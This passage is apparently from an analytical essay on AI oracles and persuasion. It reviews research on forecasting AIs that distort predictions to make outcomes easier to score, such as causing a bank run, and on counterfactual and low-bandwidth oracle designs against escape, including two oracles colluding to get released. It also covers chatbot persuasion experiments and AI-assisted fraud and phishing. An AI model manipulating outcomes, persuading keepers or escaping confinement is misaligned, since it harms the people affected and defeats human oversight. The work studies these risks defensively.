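An announcement is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still accurate once people have reacted to it. At least one fixed point exists whenever *f* is continuous, but there may be none if readers react abruptly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid outbreak exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents an outbreak, and an outbreak always occurs without it, every forecast is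 wrong.

A fixed point can also be accurate but useless. If pupils passed exactly as often as their teachers expected, a forecast of 50% for every pupil would be accurate, but nobody could use it to tell which pupils would pass.

### A newspaper forecasts a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their reaction follows the formula

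*f*(*p*) = *p* − (3/2)(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last term disappears when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these are the fixed points.

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after readers react | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

Announcements of 10% and 90% are both honest, but the bank probably survives after one and probably fails after the other. They receive the same expected quadratic score, because a likely failure is as easy to predict as a likely survival. An announcement of 60% is just as honest but scores well below both, because it leaves the outcome in doubt. An AI that maximises its expected score and may announce only fixed points will therefore choose 10% or 90%, and its choice will help decide whether the depositors lose their money.

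If the AI may announce any number, its best choice is 100%. This overstates the probability of a run by 5.4 percentage points, but it makes a run so likely that the gain in predictability outweighs the penalty for the error. The AI causes the panic because a panic is easy to forecast, even though it has no financial stake in the bank and no hostility toward it.

Most forecasts influence their readers far less than the one in this example, where the chance of a run stays close to whatever the newspaper prints.

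### How far the best report strays from the truth

In a milder case, the honest forecast is 70%, and each ten points added to the announcement raise the chance of the event by two points. The announcement that maximizes the expected quadratic score is about 77%, which makes the chance of the event about 71%. The forecaster has then overstated the chance by more than five points and raised it by about one. Lying improves the forecaster's expected score only slightly, from 0.580 to 0.585.

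Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best report is usually not a fixed point. For any strictly proper score, there are cases in which only one fixed point exists and the forecaster still does better by announcing something else. Under fairly mild assumptions about how readers' reactions vary, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, excluding forecasts that give some outcome no chance. The quadratic score shows why. It penalizes the square of the error, so a tiny step away from a fixed point adds almost no penalty. But the same step changes the predictability of the event in proportion to the step's size, unless the event has a probability of exactly one half or readers don't respond to small changes.

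They also limited how large the error can be. For the quadratic score with *n* possible outcomes, the best report satisfies

‖*p* − *f*(*p*)‖ ≤ *L* × √((*n* − 1)/*n*),

where the left side is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. *L* is the largest factor by which readers turn a change in the forecast into a change in the event. With two outcomes, this means that the announced probability can be wrong by at most *L*/2. In the milder case above, *L* is 0.2, so the error could never exceed ten points. An oracle that few people listen to therefore has little reason to mislead them, and the reason can grow as more people take its advice.

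A better scoring rule only partly fixes this. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can keep the error as small as the designer likes, but only with extremely uneven penalties. If *L* is 1 and the designer wants the distance to stay below 0.01, the rule must penalize a small mistake near 67% about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even where the yes-or-no rule works, the forecaster still prefers either the highest or the lowest fixed point.

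Changing the training works better. Developers can treat each round's outcome as given, adjust the forecast to match it, publish the new forecast and repeat. This never rewards the forecaster for influencing the outcome. In the bank example, a forecast of 50% produces a 47.6% chance of a run, so the next forecast is 47.6%, and the forecasts eventually fall to 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, readers push the chance to 71.8%, and the forecasts rise to 90%. Each final forecast matches the chance of a run it produces, and the forecaster has no incentive to steer toward one rather than the other. Premise 5 therefore holds, but the bank's survival depends on which forecast the developers happened to start with.

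### An oracle that earns nothing when people read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had already tried to remove the motive by design. They assumed the worst about the machine: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one answer it could give would eventually get it released. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

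1. Someone asks about a quantity F that software can check later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer *o*.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.

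The reward is R = I × S(F, *o*), where I equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from an answer that frightens depositors or tricks an engineer. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer. The newspaper's AI would report how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed no forecast.

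To show the difference this makes, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read them, each company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of its forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. The forecast that would come true is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the network is not rewarded for giving it. During training, the network's error fell to zero on the forecasts that nobody read but stayed well above zero on the ones that people read.

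The experiment shows the design's drawback but not its safety, because such a small network could not have manipulated anyone anyway. How much the drawback matters depends on the question. An official deciding whether to evacuate a valley wants to know how many people a flood would kill if nobody warned them, and the counterfactual oracle answers that question. An investor wants to know what a company will earn after the forecast is public, which the oracle does not predict. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer is no longer in the situation it describes.

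The erasures also limit how much the oracle can learn. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scored answers to learn from. If the question is whether a treatment works, people must sometimes run the trial without having seen the oracle's answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. The method also assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scorer. Despite these drawbacks, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adopts the idea for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate probabilities as if its output had no effect.

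### An oracle with a short list of answers

The other design from Armstrong and O'Rourke lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle write a list of answers they believe to be harmless, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A superhuman machine might persuade people to release it in an hour of conversation, but doing so with one word would be very hard.

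The oracle can still earn a reward for being right. Suppose the list contains ten shares, and the oracle must pick the one that will do best next week. The operators give it a reward of (10 − *r*)/9, where *r* is the chosen share's rank at the end of the week, so it earns 1 for picking the best share and 0 for picking the worst. For a question with no obvious correct answer, such as which research project is promising, they can fund the oracle's choice and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

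Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this oracle can benefit from influencing the outcome. If investors buy the share it names, their buying may make that share perform best. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

The restriction also weakens quickly when people ask more questions. Each yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possibilities, so twenty answers can select among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, enough to pick out one plan from a list of a million. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered operators who trust any message of up to five bits, or 32 possibilities, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. The operators could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They have approved messages the length of each half, but nobody has approved the combined message, and both oracles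 gain if it gets them released.

The same thing can happen by accident. A factory manager might ask which supplier to use for a cleaning chemical and later which storeroom has space for it. Both answers are sensible, but following both may put the chemical next to something it reacts with.

Operators can protect themselves by designing each oracle to maximize only its next reward, and by checking and scoring every answer before they ask another question. But many useful questions don't divide into parts that people can check separately. The design also rules out explanations, since the list of possible answers has to be short, and it requires the operators to know how long a message can be before it becomes dangerous. It protects against escape, but a wrong "yes" when asked whether a patient needs surgery is as harmful from this oracle as from any other.

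### Later remedies

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposed paying forecasters a fixed salary instead of paying them for accuracy. A forecast can pull an event towards it, as when people who expect inflation hurry to spend their money and push prices up. A confident forecast can also make the event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters hear that she can't lose and stay at home. In both cases, strictly proper scores give a forecaster a reason to misreport unless the true chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. Chan would combine the salary with audits, and a penalty would become more likely the further the forecast was from the truth. This could work for a bank's economists, because investigators can demand their documents, but Chan said it was unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The audit also assumes that somebody can tell a false forecast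 from a true one, and people often need a forecaster because they can't do this themselves.

Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. In the Covid example, no single forecast was right, but "there will be an outbreak unless people distance" is correct whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues showed that a correct answer exists again if the forecasts are conditional on everything through which the forecast affects the outcome. Conditional forecasts do not by themselves make the forecaster honest.

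Suppose a company can launch either product A, which has a 50% chance of success, or product B, which has a 25% chance. If a forecaster reports both chances honestly, the company launches A, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.50. If the forecaster reports 20% for A and the correct 25% for B, the company launches B, and the expected score rises to 0.625 because B's failure is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie about A because A is never launched. The probabilities come from a 2010 example by Othman and Sandholm, who proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single forecaster if the company always launches the product with the highest forecast chance of success.

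*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) solved this problem by using two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus its rival's. Making the outcome more predictable now raises both scores equally, so the gain cancels out. If one forecaster lies about product A, the other can report the true 50%. A company that believes the more favourable forecast then launches A, and the honest forecaster expects to beat the liar by 0.18. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the company makes its best choice and gets an honest forecast for it. Hudson also proved that, with a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum reward can achieve this.

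Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for their influence on a simulated decision-maker. Ordinary training produced models that were very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions dropped sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's performance stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's performance kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed much of the manipulation from models that had already learned to manipulate. However, the proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the decision-maker has to describe the options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, so the forecaster can still influence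 what he orders.

Boeken and colleagues proposed a fix that works with one forecaster. They estimate how unpredictable the event was and subtract that from the score, leaving only the penalty for error. For a yes-or-no event, the estimate needs at least two observed outcomes under each action people take, so the method is better suited to forecasting daily traffic than the failure of a bank, which can happen only once.

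Heitzig accepts that a forecast will influence people, since they asked for it to decide what to do, and tries to stop the oracle from choosing among several self-fulfilling answers. His oracle reports a range set by a fixed mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the chance of the event if the oracle declines to answer to the fixed point that people would reach by asking again and again. If the bank had a 40% chance of a run without any forecast, the oracle would say "between 10% and 40%", provided that readers don't react to a range more extremely than to the numbers inside it. The oracle then can't pick the outcome it finds easiest to predict, but the range may leave a depositor unsure what to do. To compute the range, the oracle must also estimate how people would react to forecasts that are never published, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

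### Are language models trained this way?

The results about dishonest reports assume a forecaster that chooses its announcement to maximise its expected score, including the part it gains by changing events. Ordinary language models are trained on a similar score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the standard training loss is the negative of a strictly proper score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. But the training text already exists. A model that predicts the next word of an old newspaper article can't change the article, so training never rewards it for changing what it predicts.

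Some developers now train language models specifically to forecast events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model with 14 billion parameters whose reward was −(*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, and it ranks forecasts the same way as the quadratic score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several proper scores as rewards and tested the resulting models on 965 new questions. All of them had lower Brier scores, meaning smaller errors, than the original model. These results show that the rewards improve accuracy, but not whether a model would distort a forecast to influence its readers.

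The training itself gives little opportunity for that. *AlphaBet* (2026), for instance, trains its forecasting agents on questions whose answers are already settled, so *f*(*p*) is the same for every *p* and an agent does best by reporting its honest forecast. If developers instead rewarded a model for published forecasts of future events, the forecasts could in principle affect the reward by influencing those events, though hardly at all while few people read them.

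That could change if the public relied on such systems, even different ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors on 568 yes-or-no questions, with an average correlation of 0.77. Three newspapers using three different models might therefore print nearly the same mistaken figure.

Hudson lists several ways a model might come to choose forecasts for their effects even though nobody trained it to. It might learn to search possible answers for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or the market might keep the most accurate models, which would favour those that make their own predictions come true. Or a model trained only on past events might learn to aim for a high score and keep that aim in situations where its answers affect what happens. All of these are possible, but none follows from the mathematics, which describes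 what a score-maximiser would do but not whether training produces one.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposed a test. Researchers tell a language model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then repeat the question, but tell the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicted simpler experiments only when told that the researchers would follow its answer, that would suggest it was choosing predictions because they were easy to fulfil. Nobody appears to have published results from this test.

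## How far chatbots can persuade

A forecast influences people who rely on it, but a chatbot can also argue with them and answer their objections. Premise 3 assumes that readers can judge what a chatbot writes and refuse to go along with it. Noah Smith defended this assumption in 2023 by comparing chatbots to the human influences that people already withstand. His comparison works only if chatbots are no more persuasive than people. Researchers have since tested this by randomly assigning people to chat with a chatbot, hear from a human or do neither, and then comparing their opinions.

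In 2023, before most of this evidence existed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. Most early experiments showed people a single message from a model of the GPT-3 or GPT-4 generation. Later studies tested conversations. In a study of 10,417 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Claude with videos of human advocates and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published another study of conversations. The one in *Nature* covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for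 Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, which 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* put at about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections.

Newer models were even more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four of them in August 2025. A conversation raised the share of people who wanted illegal immigrants to be eligible for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so some of the gap may reflect the time people spent on the subject. None of the chatbots refused to argue the side it was given.

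### A contest with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested whether chatbots can out-persuade skilled people in conversation. Comparisons with advertisements don't show this, because an advertisement can't reply. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

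In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or banning social media for under-16s, from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a persuader and rated the policy again. The persuader was either a human stranger or a leading AI model, and nobody told participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much further opinion moved towards the policy than it did in the control group.

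The team tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. The first group was 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For the second group, the team held a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the best tenth. The third group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters also voted on which policies the experiment would use, so they could pick the ones they expected to argue best.

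| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, and about £8 a conversation for doing well against the AI | 4 days' notice and 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes and a similar bonus | 3 weeks' notice, about 8 paid hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
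| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | £30 an hour, the same prizes and about £10 a conversation | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour and the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points. This is the average shift in support, not the share of people who changed sides, since somebody who moves from 30 to 43 still opposes the policy. The AI outperformed the human persuaders on all ten policies. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, and the best of them, a coached debater, moved opinion by 9.9 points. The AI's lead was larger among participants who began with low support for the policy than among those who already favoured it, possibly because the second group had less room to move.

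Some of the rules put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, but a campaigner at a desk would normally have prepared answers to paste in. The human persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply. They were strangers to everyone they spoke to, so the results don't show how the AI would compare with a relative or doctor. No debater argued against the AI in front of the same person, so the AI's lead is a difference between two audiences that each heard one side.

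### Speed, length and facts

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the team ran a version that had to write about 51 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before each reply.

When the AI was slowed down and had to be brief, it lost its lead and was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world and had practiced for hours. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. At full speed, the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead of the same debaters. So the AI either had no arguments that the debaters lacked, or had too few to matter in so few words.

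Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead came from the amount of information it gave. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, changed opinion more, and the difference between people and AI largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of claims. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI had to be slow and brief, its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as its scores for being understanding or enjoyable to talk to.

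This is good evidence that speed and length matter, but weaker evidence that facts do. The researchers changed the delay and the length together, and a longer message contains more of everything, including examples and replies to objections. When Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to rely on information, its persuasive effect fell from about 17 points to about 13, although the same instruction slightly helped the other three models. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which conversations with a chatbot were no more persuasive than a single basic argument.

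A reader who changes her mind after learning something relevant is judging the text well, so persuasion by facts would support premise 3 if she could check the facts. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, while she is also reading and typing. She can judge whether the argument is coherent, but not whether its figures are true, so a fluent false statistic about the pension age can persuade her as well as a true one. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were far less accurate than the human persuaders. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that most of the chatbots' statements in the *Nature* study were accurate but some were not.

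### From opinions to signatures and donations

People often say they support something and then do nothing about it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked AI models to get people to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs (*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, 2026). The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition and submitted the form.

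In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in Britain, a conversation with the AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than a conversation about something unrelated. In the second, with 9,950 people and newer models, the increase was 19.7 points. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus and made about two more clicks in a tedious task that raised money for it. The effect on clicking was not statistically significant when the petition about child poverty was excluded.

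More surprisingly, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the second experiment's eight strategies, it was 0.18. Neither differed significantly from zero. But both comparisons had few data points, and the first result is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5, so the two effects might still be loosely related.

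Telling the model to supply facts about the issue increased its effect on people's support for the petition, but not on whether they signed it. In the second experiment, that strategy was the least effective of the eight at getting people to sign, with an effect of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign had an effect of 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies had the largest effect, at 23.7. Even the worst strategy worked, which suggests that having the conversation mattered more than the technique.

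This is partly because the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, and the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Someone who loves old woodland may need no argument for protecting trees, only encouragement to sign. If she signs, her judgement has not failed, and premise 3 holds in her case. But thousands of such signatures, which would not exist without the chatbot, may still affect what a government does.

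The AI had changed participants' opinions more than experts had, but these results did not show whether it would also be better at getting people to act. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues ran their fourth experiment with 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

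In the results first published in June 2026, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.4 pence compared with the control group, and talking to Claude raised it by 17.2 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more on average. The canvassers were experienced, but street fundraisers mostly work face to face, which the experiment did not allow.

The donation result is consistent with the petition study. Claude's instructions were to explain what an individual gift would achieve, which was one of the strategies that had worked for signatures, and not to pile up facts about children in need. Participants also rated it above the canvassers for things it had not been told to do, such as helping them make a concrete plan. So AI can out-persuade experts on opinions and on at least one kind of action, but possibly for different reasons. The donation experiment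 had no slow, brief version of the AI, so it is unclear whether slowing the AI down would have helped the canvassers as much as it helped the debaters.

### How long the effects last

In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, support for in-state tuition was about 13 percentage points higher immediately after a conversation with Claude and about 5 points higher five weeks later. The effect of a video of a teacher explaining his own support faded at nearly the same rate. Participants in the contest with experts were contacted again in September 2026, about five to ten months after most of them had taken part. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

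A persuader would have to keep coming back to change someone's mind for long, but one conversation may be enough to get a signature, a payment or a vote the next day, and that act remains after the opinion fades. These experiments provide almost no evidence about the effects of talking to the same chatbot every day for months, which is how some people have come to harm.

### Getting people to listen

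Participants in all of these experiments were paid to take part, at about £12 an hour in the British studies. They had set the time aside and expected to talk to somebody. Sceptics think this is the main reason the effects look so large, and that outside a survey most people would never start the conversation.

Figures from real campaigns suggest that few voters reply to texts from AI chatbots. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group backing the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to the group's own figures, reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received a text and just over 10,000, or about 0.9%, replied. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using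 AI*, a partner at Vector Political, a company that sells a similar service, put its reply rate at 5% to 10%. But he also said that 2.5 million messages had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages.

These figures count replies, not votes, and the effect on votes may have been small. If each of the 10,000 conversations had the lasting 5-percentage-point effect that Chen and colleagues found, they would have produced roughly 500 votes in total. Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterm elections, according to research that Northeastern University reported. At that rate, 1.1 million texts would bring roughly 2,750 more people to the polls even if nobody replied, though not all of them would vote for the sender's candidate.

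Chen and colleagues had run into the same difficulty when they advertised a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote more than one message, again about 0.9%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertising. However, they assumed that chatbots would work as well in the world as in the experiment, but that videos would have only 1% of their measured effect. The 12 experts they consulted had given a median estimate of 14%. With that figure, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

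Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that anyone who wants to change a country's opinion should focus first on reaching people. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Tappin also worked on both of the Hackenburg studies, so even people who accept the experiments can hold the sceptical view. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, likewise expect that most people will keep following little political news and that lasting changes of opinion at scale will remain difficult.

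Most of the experiments let only one side speak, but a campaign also has opponents, who can make their own case, possibly with the same model, or attack the chatbot's credibility. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested such an attack with 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economic policy. ChatGPT was less able to correct the misconception when a short message had first warned them that the model was biased against their party. Learning that the persuader is a machine doesn't seem to have this effect. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, Claude was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. People apparently grow more careful when they suspect a motive, and according to premise 5 a chatbot has none.

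The argument about attention is weaker for companies whose chatbots people already use. Regular users of ChatGPT open it without being paid to, and they may ask it about an election on their own initiative. If the company slanted the answers, or somebody else gained control of them, the persuader would start with a large audience. It would probably also face less competition, because users don't normally put each question to a second chatbot. Some persuaders can also succeed with a low response rate. One reply in a hundred is poor for a political campaign, but a swindler needs only a few victims.

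### Persuasion in the developers' safety policies

AI companies have disagreed about whether to treat persuasion as a danger that could justify holding back a model. OpenAI included it among such dangers in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. It later rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion, which still allowed release. Chen and colleagues objected that the rating was based mainly on people's opinions of how persuasive the model's messages were, which are a poor guide to whether a message changes anyone's mind. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, saying it would address the problem through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them, including restrictions on political campaigning.

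Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if somebody could use it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The experiments on petitions and donations measured large effects, but they can't establish whether a model has reached this threshold, because participants usually risked losing no more than a pound or a little privacy.

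Better measurements also carry a risk, because transcripts marked with how far each conversation changed someone's mind could help to train a more persuasive model. Partly for this reason and partly for privacy, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the contest with experts, does not allow researchers to share its conversation transcripts with outsiders. The team published 24 examples, more than anyone has from the AI-box games, but outsiders can't search the full set for whatever worked best.

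### How far this is from the box

Yudkowsky claimed that a superhuman AI could talk a determined keeper into releasing it. Shifting a stranger's view of the monarchy by 13 points out of 100 is very far from that. The participants hadn't been told to resist, didn't know they were talking to a machine and lost nothing by changing their minds. A keeper would know the AI's goal and would have promised in advance to refuse. None of the experiments tested whether a chatbot could persuade someone to break such a commitment or to take an action with serious consequences.

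Experiments on chatbot persuasion report average effects, which are useful to a campaign that wants to shift many people slightly. They are the wrong measure for a confined AI, which needs to persuade only one guard to release it. Suppose the chance of persuading any single guard during a shift is one in a thousand. An experiment with a thousand conversations might easily miss this risk, but over a thousand shifts the chance of at least one release would be about 63%. A low average effect therefore doesn't show that confinement is safe, nor does a high one show that a particular guard would ever give in.

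The results do refute a more common assumption, that a text-only machine can be no more persuasive than the people whose influence we already know how to handle. Publicly available models have beaten champion debaters at changing opinions in a text conversation, using ordinary arguments delivered very fast. This suggests making the machine write briefly and slowly, a precaution the early writers on oracles would have recognised. In the experiment, doing so removed the AI's lead, but the slowed version still moved people by nearly ten points.

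## Fraud and impersonation

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for real policies and charities. A fraudster can lie about who is writing and where the money will go, so even a reader who weighs the message carefully may lose her savings.

Fraud also involves two readers, while the text-only argument assumes only one. The criminal reads the chatbot's output and decides to use it. The victim reads it later, usually without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. According to premise 3, the reader can judge the text and refuse, but usually the only reader who knows its source is the criminal, who wants the fraud to work. Premise 5 can be true and the fraud can still happen, because the criminal has a stake in the outcome even if the chatbot has none.

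### The steps of a fraud

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, information or access. Suppose a fraudster wants a building firm to pay him instead of its timber supplier.

1. He chooses a target, the clerk who pays the firm's invoices.
2. He gathers details, such as the names of the supplier and of a current project.
3. He makes contact, posing as a new employee of the supplier.
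4. He builds trust by exchanging a few ordinary messages about deliveries.
5. He makes the request, asking the clerk to send the next payment to a new account.
6. He collects the money and moves it on before anyone notices.

Steps 3 to 5 consist entirely of text, so a chatbot can write every message and the fraudster only has to paste it into an email. The chatbot can also help with steps 1 and 2 by summarising whatever the fraudster gives it. It can't do step 6, which requires bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets and people willing to run them.

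Large criminal organisations already divide the work in roughly this way. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in the trade, mostly trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff followed scripts to make first contact and build trust. Once a target trusted them, they had to hand the conversation to senior staff, who took the money.

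The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted a victim's messages into ChatGPT, then pasted the suggested reply into their chat with the victim. They also used it to translate and to make rough drafts sound like an upper-class professional. A system that only displays text fits easily into this routine because a captive worker sends its output to the victim.

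### Phishing trials

A single phishing email can carry out most of these steps. Spear phishing, which tailors the email to its recipient, works better but used to take up a person's time for every target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could do the tailoring. They recruited 101 people through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of email. For the AI emails, a program searched the web for information about the person, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an invitation based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful 88% of the time.

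Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory security training. Their software looked up each email address, and small open models on the researchers' own hardware wrote the tailored emails. A researcher with phishing expertise wrote another 100 by hand from the same kind of information, spending seven minutes on each. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked the link.

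| Email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised by an expert | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, then checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |

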